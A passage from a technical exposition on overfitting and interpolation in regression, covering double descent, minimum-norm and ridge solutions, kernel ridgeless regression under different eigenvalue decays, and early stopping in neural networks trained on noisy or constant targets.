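This is double descent without the first descent. In the usual curve, extra features at first reduce the error because they reduce bias. The error then rises to a peak near p = n and falls again beyond it. With no signal, there is no bias to remove, so the error is lowest with no features, when the model predicts zero. It rises to the peak, then falls back towards that minimum without going below it. Even with 10,000 features, the excess risk only matches that of the sample mean.

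The peak occurs because the last inputs are nearly linear combinations of the others. At p = n, each Dᵢ² is the square of a single Gaussian, which is often close to zero, and fitting the noise in the corresponding label then takes very large coefficients. For the same reason, adding observations can increase the excess risk. With 110 features, it rises from 0.85σ² at 50 observations to 11.1σ² at 100, then falls to 1.24σ² at 200.

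### Why extreme width helps

Past the peak, each new feature adds a dimension in which the method can fit the noise. With p = 10,000 and n = 100, Dᵢ² is about 9,900, so a coefficient vector of length about 0.01 is enough to fit a label of size one. When the model fits all 100 labels exactly, its predictions at new inputs have a typical size of only 0.1σ.

Two random inputs in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so coefficients that fit the training inputs have hardly any effect on the prediction at a new input. The fitted function resembles the narrow spikes described in the previous section.

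Zero happens to be the right answer here, but the method would move towards zero whatever the answer was. Suppose that the target is a constant c and that the modeller neither subtracts the mean nor includes an intercept. The features average zero, so they cannot represent c, and the method fits it as if it were more noise. The excess risk is then

c² + (c² + σ²)n/(p − n − 1).

With c = σ and 10,000 features, that is 1.02σ², almost all of it from predicting roughly zero when the answer is c.

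Bunea, Strimas-Mackey and Wegkamp (2020), in *Interpolating Predictors in High-Dimensional Factor Regression*, prove a general version of this limit. When the features vary in many more directions than there are observations, the ratio of the minimum-norm interpolator's expected squared error to that of predicting zero approaches one. They conclude that the interpolator is not useful in that regime, since predicting zero does as well. But if the target has mean zero and the inputs cannot predict it, predicting zero is optimal, so the interpolator's error approaches the lowest possible.

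The survey *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (2021) splits the fitted function into two parts, one that interpolates the noiseless labels and one that interpolates only the noise. It calls interpolation harmless when the second part contributes little error. When the target is zero, the first part is zero everywhere, so good prediction requires only that interpolation be harmless.

### A lower bound for every linear interpolating model

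Some other solution of Xb = y might predict better than the minimum-norm one. Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2019), in *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression*, find the limit on this improvement. Their argument holds for any linear regression function xᵀβ and any invertible feature covariance matrix Σ.

Take any interpolating coefficients b, chosen in any way, and let e = b − β be their error. The labels are y = Xβ + ε, where ε lists the noise terms, so Xb = y implies

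Xe = ε.

The error vector therefore has to interpolate the noise, whatever β is. The excess risk of b is eᵀΣe.

The next step is to whiten the features, which means transforming them so that they are uncorrelated and have variance one. Write B = XΣ^(−1/2) for the whitened training inputs and u = Σ^(1/2)e for the error in the new coordinates. Then Bu = ε, and the excess risk is ‖u‖². No solution of Bu = ε is shorter than the minimum-norm one, so

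excess risk ≥ εᵀ(BBᵀ)⁻¹ε.

If the original features are Gaussian, the whitened ones are independent standard Gaussians, and the right-hand side averages σ²n/(p − n − 1), as before. Every linear interpolator has at least this excess risk on average, even one chosen with full knowledge of β and the noise. With isotropic features and a target of zero, the minimum-norm interpolator attains the bound, so no other linear interpolator could improve on the last four rows of the table.

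Muthukumar and colleagues turn this into a bound that holds with high probability for a single training sample. For Gaussian features it is

σ²n(1 − δ)/(√p + 2√n)²,

where δ, between zero and one, trades a higher bound against a higher probability. With n = 100 and σ² = 1, even δ = 0 gives only 0.11 at p = 110, where the exact average is 11.1. At p = 10,000 it gives 0.007, against 0.010. The bound therefore has the right order of magnitude for very wide models but misses the peak. The printed corollary also adds a further σ² to the bound, which the proof does not support, because the paper's definition of test error has already subtracted σ². If the extra term belonged there, interpolation could never become harmless, and the paper's main finding is that it can.

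For non-Gaussian features with similarly light tails, the bound is of order σ²n/p. If the number of features grows only in proportion to the number of observations, the excess risk of an interpolating model cannot vanish.

Holzmüller's bound concerns the average and needs much less. For p at or above n, the excess risk of ridgeless regression is at least

σ²n/(p + 1 − n).

The geometry above explains this. A whitened input has an average squared length of one per dimension, so Dᵢ² averages p − n + 1 for any distribution. The average of a reciprocal is at least the reciprocal of the average, so 1/Dᵢ² averages at least 1/(p − n + 1). At n = 100 and σ² = 1, the bound is 9.1 for p = 110 and 100 for p = 100, so it captures the peak. The proof uses whitened features, so combining it with the argument of Muthukumar and colleagues extends the bound to every linear interpolating model, provided the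 regression function is linear in the features.

The main condition is that X almost surely has full rank, which means that no training input is a linear combination of the others. Holzmüller verifies this for polynomial features, random Fourier features (sines and cosines with random frequencies) and the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. These include the kind of random features that researchers have fitted to stock returns. The proof does not cover ReLU networks, whose activation function is linear for positive inputs, because their features can be linearly dependent.

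Holzmüller also trained feature maps to reduce the error from label noise, with 30 features and either 15 or 60 observations. The results support the conjecture that the best features are spread uniformly over a sphere, which only multiplies the error in the Gaussian formula by (p − 2)/p. Better features therefore barely reduce the peak. The bound does not apply to models with infinitely many features, such as the lookup table of the previous section.

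### Features with unequal variances

When p exceeds n, the scale of the features affects the minimum-norm solution. Suppose n = 100 and there are 90 features with enormous variance and 10,000 with variance one. The high-variance features can fit the labels with tiny coefficients, so the minimum-norm solution uses them almost as ordinary least squares on those 90 features would. Its excess risk is about 10σ², although the lower bound for interpolating models is only 0.01σ².

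*On Optimal Interpolation in Linear Regression* (Oravkin and Rebeschini, 2021) constructs a case in which this gap grows without limit. The paper avoids the gap by multiplying each gradient descent step by Σ⁻¹, which leads from any fixed starting point to the interpolating solution with the lowest variance. If the target is zero and the descent starts at zero, that solution attains the lower bound. The modeller must know or estimate Σ but does not need to know the true coefficients.

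In 2020 Bartlett, Long, Lugosi and Tsigler worked out which covariance matrices make the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator benign. Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of Σ, which are the variances of the features along uncorrelated directions. Two effective ranks describe the directions that remain after the first k:

r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)/λ_(k+1)  and  R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ)²/Σᵢ₍ᵢ>ₖ₎ λᵢ².

Each counts the remaining directions, giving less weight to the small ones, and both equal p − k when the remaining eigenvalues are all the same. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a fixed multiple of n. As long as k* is well below n, label noise adds a variance of order

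σ²(k*/n + n/R_(k*)).

The first k* directions behave like ordinary least squares with k* features, and the rest behave like a very wide isotropic model. For overfitting to be benign, both terms must go to zero as n grows. This requires that the large directions be few compared with n, and that the small ones be far more numerous than n and similar in size. With ten very large features instead of the 90 above, k* is 10 and the two terms are 0.1 and 0.01.

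If the regression function is not zero, r₀/n must also go to zero to limit the bias, with the largest eigenvalue fixed at one. Isotropic features with p far above n violate this condition because r₀ is then p, and the model predicts nearly zero and misses the signal. When the regression function is zero, the condition is unnecessary, so more covariance matrices are benign for a trivial target than for an informative one.

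Interpolating models with far more features than observations can learn a real signal if it lies along a few strong directions in the features. Bunea and colleagues study a model in which the features are noisy measurements of K hidden factors and the target depends on the same factors. The variance is then at most of order (n/p + K/n) log n, and the bias also vanishes if the factors are strong enough compared with the measurement noise. In a similar model, Hastie and colleagues find that once p exceeds n, the error keeps falling as features are added, because each new feature is another measurement of the same factors.

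### How much signal interpolation needs

If the features are again isotropic and the true coefficients β have squared length r², the regression function has variance r² and the signal-to-noise ratio is r²/σ². Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains geometrically how much of this signal the minimum-norm interpolator recovers. The training inputs span a random n-dimensional subspace of the p-dimensional feature space, and the projection of β onto that subspace has on average a fraction n/p of β's squared length. The interpolator recovers this projection and sets the rest of β to zero. With γ = p/n, the missing signal adds r²(1 − 1/γ) to the excess risk.

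For large n and p, the excess risk is therefore

- σ²γ/(1 − γ) when γ is below one,
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ is above one.

Hastie and colleagues prove this for features with independent entries, Gaussian or not. They call r²(1 − 1/γ) the bias, which they define with the training inputs held fixed. Rocks and Mehta (2020), in *Memorizing without overfitting*, object that such definitions differ from the standard one and have caused much of the disagreement about bias and variance in large models. The standard definition also averages over training inputs, so the mean of β̂ is β/γ and the squared bias is r²(1 − 1/γ)². The remaining r²(1 − 1/γ)/γ is variance from the random choice of inputs, present even without label noise. The total is the same under both definitions, and both parts are zero when β is zero.

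Predicting zero has an excess risk of r². Above γ = 1, interpolation does better only if σ²/(γ − 1) is less than r²/γ, that is, if

r²/σ² > γ/(γ − 1).

The right-hand side is always greater than one. At γ = 2, the features must account for more than two thirds of the variance of the labels. The nearest-neighbour rule also needed a ratio above one, even though it passes on far more noise than a very wide linear model. Making the linear model wider doesn't lower the required ratio below one, because the recovered signal, r²/γ, shrinks in nearly the same proportion as the noise.

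Even when the ratio is above the threshold, the benefit may be small. At a ratio of 5 and γ = 100, the excess risk is 4.96σ², compared with 5σ² for predicting zero. The best γ above one at that ratio is about 1.8, where the excess risk is 3.5σ².

When γ < 1, least squares beats predicting zero if the signal-to-noise ratio r²/σ² exceeds γ/(1 − γ). Equivalently, the number of observations per feature must exceed 1 + σ²/r². A signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 requires more than 101 observations per feature. With 20 features, that is about 168 years of monthly data.

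In practice, adding features can also bring in predictors that were missing before. Hastie and colleagues examine this by letting the observed features capture only a share of the signal, a share that rises with γ. When the total signal-to-noise ratio is above one, the lowest error can then occur beyond γ = 1. When it is one or less, interpolation is still worse than predicting zero at every γ. The missing features act as additional label noise, which makes it harder for interpolation to beat predicting zero.

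### The optimal ridge penalty

A ridge penalty allows the model to use a weak signal without fitting all of the noise. Dobriban and Wager (2015), in *High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Prediction*, assume that each true coefficient is an independent random draw with mean zero and variance r²/p. For large n and p, the best penalty is

λ* = γσ²/r²,

the feature ratio divided by the signal-to-noise ratio. In the Gaussian case this follows from Bayes' rule, which weighs the noise variance σ² against the variance r²/p of a coefficient. As r² goes to zero, λ* grows without bound and every coefficient shrinks to zero. For a target that the features cannot predict at all, the best ridge regression is the trivial predictor.

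The table shows the results of these formulas for isotropic features with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01. Excess risks are in units of σ², and predicting zero has an excess risk of 0.0100.

| Feature ratio γ | Signal-to-noise ratio needed to beat zero without a penalty | Excess risk, no penalty | Best penalty λ* | Excess risk, best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 | 1 | 0.0050 |
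| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 10 | 0.0091 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 | 50 | 0.0098 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.01 | 200 | 0.00995 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 1,000 | 0.00999 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.020 | 10,000 | 0.009999 |

With the best penalty there is no peak, and ridge regression always does better than predicting zero. The improvement is substantial only when there are many observations per feature. At γ = 2 the improvement is 0.00005σ², far too small to detect in a realistic test sample.

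In the unpenalised column, increasing γ from 2 to 100 cuts the excess risk from 1.01 to 0.020. This drop can make interpolation look safe, but the wider model still has twice the excess risk of always predicting zero. Its total expected squared error is 1.020σ², against 1.010σ² for zero, so its out-of-sample R² is about −1%.

Hastie and colleagues prove that for isotropic features the best ridge penalty is always positive and that, in large samples, leave-one-out cross-validation finds a penalty that performs equally well. Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each training label from a model fitted to all the others, so fitting noise does not improve the score.

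### When the noise is low

The same penalty formula shows why interpolation can be a good idea. If the noise variance σ² goes to zero while the signal stays fixed, λ* also goes to zero. *Memorize to Generalize* (Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi, 2022) examines how large the training error can be before prediction on new data suffers. It fixes the signal variance at one and takes γ above one, so that interpolation is possible.

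For isotropic features and small σ², they find that the largest training error compatible with the best possible prediction is approximately

σ⁴/(σ² + 1 − 1/γ).

This is far below the noise variance because it shrinks in proportion to σ⁴. At γ = 2 and σ² = 0.01, it is about 0.0002, or one fiftieth of the noise variance, so a modeller who stopped fitting when the training error reached 0.01 would have stopped too early. Once the training error exceeds a certain multiple of σ⁴, the excess risk rises at least in proportion to the training error. The result covers all linear estimators and, when the coefficients and noise are Gaussian, essentially any estimator.

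Fitting this closely helps because the labels are mostly signal. With more features than observations, the training sample contains information about only part of β, and leaving a residual on the training labels discards some of that information. Exact interpolation is only slightly worse than optimal. In the example, the minimum-norm interpolator has an excess risk of 0.5100, compared with 0.5096 for the best ridge regression and 1 for predicting zero.

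Cheng and colleagues suggest that low label noise may be one reason interpolating networks do well on image benchmarks such as ImageNet, whose creators often left out images that annotators disagreed about.

Their analysis implies the opposite when noise dominates. The exact threshold is the average of σ⁴/(s + σ²) over the eigenvalues s of XXᵀ/p, which average one. With σ² = 100, a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01, the threshold is about 99. Predicting zero gives a training error of 101, so the best ridge regression removes only about 2% of it. The minimum-norm interpolator removes all of it, and at γ = 2 its excess risk is about 100 times that of predicting zero.

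## Kernel regression without a penalty in fixed dimension

In the previous section, the modeller chose how many features to create, whereas kernel regression uses infinitely many at once. A kernel K(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are and implicitly determines the features. Two common choices, each with a bandwidth w, are the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), and the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/w²). Both equal one when the inputs coincide and fall towards zero as the inputs move apart. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak at distance zero, while the Gaussian kernel is smooth there.

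The prediction at a new input x is

f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y,

where K is now the n × n matrix of similarities among the training inputs, k(x) lists the similarities between x and each training input, I is the identity matrix and δ is a ridge penalty. If δ is zero, the model reproduces every label. Kernel regression is a linear smoother, so for a target of zero its excess risk is all variance. The model can interpolate at any sample size, even if the number of input dimensions d stays fixed. The harm then depends on how quickly the variances of the features decline.

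### Eigenvalues and the error formula

A kernel of this kind is a sum over its eigenfunctions φᵢ,

K(x, x′) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′).

Each eigenfunction has a mean square of one, the product of any two different eigenfunctions averages zero, and the eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … fall towards zero. Kernel regression is ridge regression on the features √λᵢφᵢ(x). For inputs spread evenly around a circle, the eigenfunctions are a constant and the sine and cosine waves, and slower waves have larger eigenvalues. A function Σvᵢφᵢ has squared norm Σvᵢ²/λᵢ, so fast waves add heavily to the norm that the minimum-norm interpolator minimizes. The smoother the kernel, the faster the eigenvalues fall and the more fast waves add to the norm.

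Mallinar and colleagues start from an approximation that several groups derived with methods from statistical physics. It gives each eigenfunction a score between zero and one for how fully the model learns it,

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ),

where the number κ solves ΣLᵢ + δ/κ = n. Without a penalty the scores add up to n, so n labels pay for n eigenfunctions' worth of learning. The expected squared error on new labels is then approximately

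n/(n − ΣLᵢ²) × (σ² + Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ²),

where the vᵢ are the coefficients of the regression function. The second sum is the part of the target that the model has not learned. It is zero for a target of zero, and for any fixed combination of the eigenfunctions it vanishes as n grows, so in the limit only the noise and its multiplier remain.

With p equal eigenvalues and no penalty, every score is n/p, and the formula gives an excess risk of σ²n/(p − n). For large samples this agrees with the exact result for isotropic Gaussian features.

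Without a penalty, the scores Lᵢ add up to n, so the denominator n − ΣLᵢ² equals ΣLᵢ(1 − Lᵢ). Only partly learned eigenfunctions contribute to it. If the model learns n eigenfunctions completely and none of the others, the denominator is zero and the error is infinite, as it is for least squares with as many features as observations, at the peak of double descent. If the same total score is spread thinly over many more eigenfunctions, the multiplier stays close to one.

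### Three kinds of eigenvalue decay

From this formula, Mallinar and colleagues derive the limiting error for several rates of decay.

| Ridge penalty | Eigenvalues | Limit of expected squared error | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed δ > 0 | Any with a finite sum | σ² | Benign |
| None | 1/(i (log i)^α), α > 1 | σ² | Benign |
| None | i^(−α), α > 1 | ασ² | Tempered |
| None | i^(−log i) or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic |

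For the tempered case they evaluate two integrals, and they remark that so simple an answer suggests a shorter proof. The following argument is shorter. With λᵢ = i^(−α), the score is L = 1/(1 + κi^α), and treating i as continuous gives i × dL/di = −αL(1 − L). Integrating by parts, the area under L is α times the area under L(1 − L). The first area is n and the second is n − ΣLᵢ², so their ratio, which is the multiplier, is α. Extra data stretches the curve of scores over more eigenfunctions without changing its shape, so it does not reduce the error.

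The decay in the second row is so slow that Mallinar and colleagues know of no familiar kernel that has it in finite dimension. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) gives a single criterion, based on the effective rank r_k from the previous section, that also covers decay rates between those in the rows. As k grows, overfitting is benign if k/r_k goes to zero, tempered if it converges to a positive number and catastrophic if it grows without bound. For eigenvalues i^(−α), the ratio approaches α − 1, which is also the limiting excess risk in units of σ².

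The ridge penalty in the first row stays fixed while the squared loss is summed over all n labels, so its weight relative to the data falls like 1/n, yet the fit is still benign. A penalised model does not interpolate, but Mallinar and colleagues point out that changing the kernel can make it do so. Adding δ to K(x, x′) only when x and x′ are the same point makes the model fit every training label exactly, while its predictions at new inputs remain those of ridge regression. The result is the lookup table from the earlier sections, with ridge regression in place of the sample mean.

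### Laplace and Gaussian kernels

In d dimensions, the eigenvalues of the Laplace kernel decay like i^(−α) with α = 1 + 1/d, so the formula gives a limiting excess risk of σ²/d. The Gaussian kernel's eigenvalues decay like exp(−i^(2/d)), which is faster than any power law, so its error diverges.

A penalty reverses this ranking. For a target of zero and a fixed δ, the formula implies that the Gaussian kernel's excess risk falls like 1/n, up to powers of log n, because few of its eigenvalues are large enough to matter. The Laplace kernel's excess risk falls like n^(−1/(d+1)), so in ten dimensions halving it takes about 2,000 times as much data. Halving the sample mean's excess risk takes only twice as much.

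Mallinar and colleagues tested the predictions on pure noise. They drew inputs uniformly from a unit sphere and labels from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance one, regardless of the input, so the regression function was zero. They measured the excess risk, which here is the squared distance of the model's predictions from zero, and plotted its median over 100 runs at each sample size.

- The Gaussian kernel with δ = 0.1 had an error that fell towards zero as n grew.
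- The Laplace kernel without a penalty had an error that levelled off above zero.
- The Gaussian kernel without a penalty had an error that eventually rose with n. On higher-dimensional spheres the rise began at larger samples.

The three curves agree qualitatively with the theorem, but the size of the Gaussian kernel's error is harder to interpret. The formula predicts an average, while a median leaves out the rare samples in which two inputs nearly coincide and the fit swings wildly, so the median can be lower than the prediction. Rounding error can have the opposite effect, because the kernel matrix has such small eigenvalues that inverting it magnifies the error.

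A second experiment replaced the eigenfunctions with 10,000 independent Gaussian variables whose variances followed an exact power law. With 1,024 observations, the error was already close to ασ². This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about real kernels, because the experiment builds in the formula's main assumption.

### A check in one dimension

For inputs on a line, the limit for the Laplace kernel can be worked out without the formula. Bartlett and colleagues compare the minimum-norm interpolator to a rope hanging from nails at the training points. Between two neighbouring nails, its shape depends only on those two labels. Let a be the distance between the neighbours divided by the bandwidth. At a fraction t of the way across, the weights on the two labels are

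sinh((1 − t)a)/sinh(a) and sinh(ta)/sinh(a).

As the sample grows with the bandwidth fixed, a goes to zero and the weights approach 1 − t and t. The interpolant becomes the piecewise-linear one from the first section, which has an excess risk of 2σ²/3. The spectral formula gives α = 2 in one dimension, and so an excess risk of σ². It correctly predicts tempered overfitting but overstates the excess risk by half.

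The error probably comes from assuming that the eigenfunctions behave like independent Gaussian variables. On a circle they are waves that all depend on one number, the angle. They are uncorrelated, but the values of the two slowest waves at a point determine the values of all the others. Cheng, Lucchi and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Overfitting in Kernel Ridgeless Regression Through the Eigenspectrum*, prove tempered and catastrophic overfitting for features with light tails. They find that independence of the features is important for guaranteeing the tempered result, and they question the use of the Gaussian approximation for kernels.

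The experiments of Mallinar and colleagues do not rule out such a correction. On spheres of different dimensions, the Laplace kernel's excess risk at large n fell roughly in proportion to 1/d, but the results did not show whether the limit was σ²/d or a smaller multiple of it.

The formula fails more severely for the Gaussian kernel when the inputs are evenly spaced. With n points spaced evenly around a circle and a fixed bandwidth, the interpolator for large n is almost entirely a mixture of the n lowest-frequency waves. Such a mixture has the same mean square between the points as at the points, so the excess risk approaches σ² and does not diverge. Divergence requires unevenly spaced inputs. If two inputs nearly coincide but have different labels, the interpolator must be steep between them, and because a function built from low-frequency waves cannot turn quickly, it overshoots far into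 the surrounding gap.

### Proofs that smooth interpolation fails

Several theorems prove that kernel regression without a penalty fails in fixed dimension, and they do not rely on the Gaussian approximation. Most prove only that the excess risk stays above some positive constant and do not give its value.

*Consistency of Interpolation with Laplace Kernels is a High-Dimensional Phenomenon* (Rakhlin and Zhai, 2018) began this line of work. The noise is plus or minus one with equal probability, and the inputs come from a density on the unit ball that is bounded above and away from zero. With probability close to one, the lower bound on the error holds for every bandwidth at once, so choosing the bandwidth after seeing the data does not help.

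Buchholz (2022), in *Kernel interpolation in Sobolev spaces is not consistent in low dimensions*, extended the result to other kernels and explained the two ways in which interpolation fails. Neighbouring inputs are typically about n^(−1/d) apart. If the bandwidth is wider than that, the fitted function changes little over such distances, so the error at a training input persists throughout a ball of volume about 1/n. Together, the n balls fill a constant fraction of the space. If the bandwidth is much narrower, the fitted function consists of small bumps at the training inputs and is almost zero elsewhere, so it misses the regression function.

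The second failure disappears when the regression function is zero. Rakhlin and Zhai's lower bound for narrow bandwidths is proportional to the size of the regression function, and they assume that it is not zero everywhere. The rope illustrates why they need this. For evenly spaced inputs and a target of zero, its excess risk is

σ²(coth(a)/a − 1/sinh²(a)).

This is 0.59σ² when the spacing equals the bandwidth, 0.10σ² when it is ten times the bandwidth and 0.01σ² when it is a hundred times. Tuning the bandwidth on held-out data would therefore favour narrow spikes, which keep predictions close to zero away from the training inputs. If the best predictor is a nonzero constant, that constant has to be subtracted from the labels first, as with the minimum-norm linear model, because at a spacing of ten bandwidths the weights halfway between two inputs add up to only 0.013.

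Later theorems differ in which interpolators and targets they cover. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) treats evenly spaced inputs, which makes very smooth kernels tractable. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, bounds only the variance. Yang proves a lower bound for a small penalty, where the variance is easier to analyse, and this bound also holds for interpolation because removing the penalty cannot reduce the variance. Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, drop the kernel and consider any interpolating function that is nearly as smooth as possible.

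In these results, a smooth function is one with a small Sobolev norm, which measures the size of the function and its derivatives up to some order. Buchholz calls that order s and measures the derivatives by their average square. Karhadkar and colleagues call it k and allow an average pth power.

| Result | Interpolators | Regression function | Other main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakhlin and Zhai | Laplace kernel, any bandwidth | Smooth, not zero everywhere | Odd d |
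| Buchholz | Sobolev kernels with d/2 < s < 3d/4, any bandwidth below one | Smooth, not zero everywhere | Gaussian noise; covers the Laplace kernel for d above 2 |
| *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* | Kernels that depend only on x − x′, any bandwidth | Not zero everywhere | Evenly spaced inputs |
| Yang | One fixed kernel with power-law eigenvalues | May be zero | A limit on how large the eigenfunctions can get |
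| Karhadkar and colleagues | Any function with nearly the smallest Sobolev norm, d/p < k < 1.5d/p | May be zero | Light-tailed labels; input density bounded above and away from zero |

Yang's conclusion under squared loss is slightly weaker than the others. For well-behaved eigenfunctions, the excess risk falls more slowly than any power of 1/n, if it falls at all. If the error measure also gives some weight to roughness, Yang's lower bound grows with n.

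The upper limits on smoothness come from the method of proof. Buchholz explains that the norm of a moderately smooth interpolator depends on the average distance between neighbouring inputs, whereas the norm of a very smooth one depends on the closest pair in the sample. The proof does not work in the second case, although Buchholz conjectures that smoother kernels fail too. It therefore does not cover the Gaussian kernel at random inputs.

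### How much roughness benign interpolation needs

Karhadkar and colleagues allow the norm to exceed the smallest possible value by a factor M. Their lower bound on the excess risk under squared loss is a constant times

M^(−pd/(kp − d)).

The proof first builds an interpolating function from separate bumps, which gives an upper bound on the smallest possible norm. It then shows that many training points have noisy labels and no close neighbours. A function with a norm near the minimum cannot return quickly to the regression function around each such point, and the resulting errors add up.

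The bound also shows that the narrow spikes of the earlier sections are about as good as any interpolator with the same norm can be. Suppose the regression function is zero and the interpolator has a bump of radius r at each training input, with r much smaller than the typical spacing n^(−1/d). The bumps fill a share of the space of order nr^d, so the excess risk is of order σ²nr^d. This function's norm exceeds the smallest norm of any interpolator by a factor of order (rn^(1/d))^(−(kp − d)/p), and putting that factor into the bound gives nr^d again.

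With the Laplace kernel's smoothness in three dimensions, the exponent in the bound is −6, so doubling the permitted norm could reduce the excess risk by a factor of up to about 64. A method that minimises the norm does not get this reduction, because it uses the widest bumps that fit the data.

### Why more dimensions soften the damage

In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to the dth power of its radius. If the noise in a label affects predictions out to half the distance to the next input, the affected share of that neighbourhood is one half in one dimension and about a thousandth in ten. This reasoning leads to lower bounds that fall exponentially with d, such as Rakhlin and Zhai's. For the Laplace kernel, the spectral formula suggests that the excess error falls more slowly, as σ²/d. In that formula ΣLᵢ²/n equals 1/(d + 1), so in higher dimensions the model learns more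 eigenfunctions, but each less completely.

For the Gaussian kernel, extra dimensions postpone the divergence. On logarithmic scales, the eigenvalues exp(−i^(2/d)) have a slope of −(2/d)i^(2/d), which becomes steeper than −1 only when i exceeds (d/2)^(d/2), or about 3,000 in ten dimensions and ten billion in twenty. These figures are rough because they omit constants that depend on the bandwidth, but they are consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that a Gaussian kernel on a 1,000-dimensional sphere had not begun to diverge with a million observations. The method can therefore look harmless at every sample size a forecaster will have, even though it is catastrophic in the limit.

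If the dimension grows along with the sample, interpolation can become benign. Bartlett and colleagues give a bound for kernels that depend on the inner product of two inputs whose coordinates are independent and light-tailed. When n lies between d^m and d^(m+1) for a whole number m, the variance is at most of order

σ²(d^m/n + n/d^(m+1)).

The model has enough data to estimate the roughly d^m polynomial terms of degree m or less, and the first part of the bound is the error from estimating them. The higher-degree terms, which are far more numerous, absorb the remaining noise and act like a ridge penalty. With d = 100 and constants ignored, the bound is 0.2σ² at 1,000 observations, about σ² at 10,000 and 0.2σ² again at 100,000. Its lowest value in each range of sample sizes is 2σ²/√d, so it goes to zero only if d grows.

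On a sphere, the kernel that describes the training of very wide ReLU networks has eigenvalues that decay at the same rate as the Laplace kernel's. The formula also predicts tempered overfitting for such networks when they are trained until they fit every label, with an excess risk of order σ²/d.

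## Neural networks trained on a constant target plus noise

The formula for wide ReLU networks assumes that their weights barely move during training. In 2022 Mallinar and colleagues also trained a network of ordinary size on a constant target. The inputs were random points on the unit sphere in five dimensions, and each label was 1 plus Gaussian noise with variance 1. Always predicting 1 is therefore optimal, with an expected squared error of 1. The network had four layers of about 500 ReLU units, and each step of gradient descent used the whole training sample.

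Training time t is the learning rate times the number of steps. By about t = 3, the test error was close to 1 at every sample size n. Around t = 4, the training error fell below 1 and the test error began to rise. It rose for the rest of training and levelled off above 1. For the larger samples, the final test error hardly depended on n, so overfitting was tempered.

The turning point near σ² follows from the link between training error and memorised noise in the first section. If σ² is 1 and the training error is 0.5, the average covariance between the noise and the fitted values must be at least half the difference between those two numbers, or 0.25, so the fitted values are following the noise. The lookup table also fits the noise, but this doesn't make its predictions at new inputs worse. The network's test error rose, which means it also spread the noise to new inputs.

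### How early stopping limits variance

Kernel regression trained by gradient descent from zero provides an exact account of early stopping. With very small steps, the fitted values at the training inputs after time t are

(I − e^(−2tK/n))y,

where K is the matrix of similarities from the previous section. Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s, the model has fitted a share 1 − e^(−2ts/n) of the labels. Ridge regression fits a share s/(s + δ), so stopping at time t resembles a ridge penalty δ of about n/(2t). Directions with large eigenvalues come first in both cases.

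For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the constant function is one of these directions, and its eigenvalue is proportional to n. The factor of n cancels, so learning the constant takes about the same time at any sample size. Label noise is spread equally over all n eigenvectors, most of which have small eigenvalues. If the model has fitted m directions and little of the others, its variance is roughly mσ²/n, as for least squares with m coefficients. If it has fitted only the constant, its prediction is close to the sample mean.

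Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, prove how long fitting the noise must take. If no input has a similarity to itself above κ, the expected training error at time t is at least

σ² − 2σ√(κt/n).

If σ² and κ are both 1, the training error cannot reach 0.5 before t = n/16, which is t = 100 for 1,600 observations and t = 10,000 for 160,000. A larger sample therefore lengthens the period in which the model has learned the constant but little of the noise.

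These results hold for a fixed kernel. Montanari and Urbani (2025: *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*) find a similar delay in networks that learn their own features. They use an approximation from statistical physics to follow a two-layer network with m hidden units, trained on labels that depend on one direction in the inputs, plus noise. If the initial output weights are small, the network learns that direction in a time that does not depend on m. It starts to overfit noticeably only after a time of order m, so a wider network overfits later.

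If training continues, the network eventually fits every label and loses the direction it had learned. Its test error then equals that of a kernel method whose features do not depend on the data. A constant target has no direction to learn, but the network can still add variance to its predictions.

### Flipped labels and noisy images

In 2022 Mallinar and colleagues ran a classification version of the constant-target experiment. The correct label was always +1, and they flipped a fixed share of the training labels to −1. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 units on up to 360,000 inputs from a sphere in ten dimensions, until the mean squared training error was at most 0.0001. Even with few flipped labels and a large sample, the network did not learn to predict +1 everywhere.

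In the classification tests, as the sample grew, the plot of error on correctly labelled test data against the fraction p of flipped training labels approached a straight line with a slope of about one. With 10% of the training labels flipped, a network's error rate was therefore about 10 percentage points higher than with clean labels. The nearest-neighbour rule has the same slope on a constant target because it copies a label that is wrong with probability p.

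The same pattern appeared in Wide ResNets, which are deep image-recognition networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, networks that fitted every flipped label made more test errors as the noise increased, and larger samples did not remove the difference. On SVHN, a set of house-number images, the networks had to tell zeros from ones. Those trained until they interpolated had an error roughly proportional to the noise. When training stopped at a time chosen by cross-validation, the error approached zero as the sample grew, even with substantial noise.

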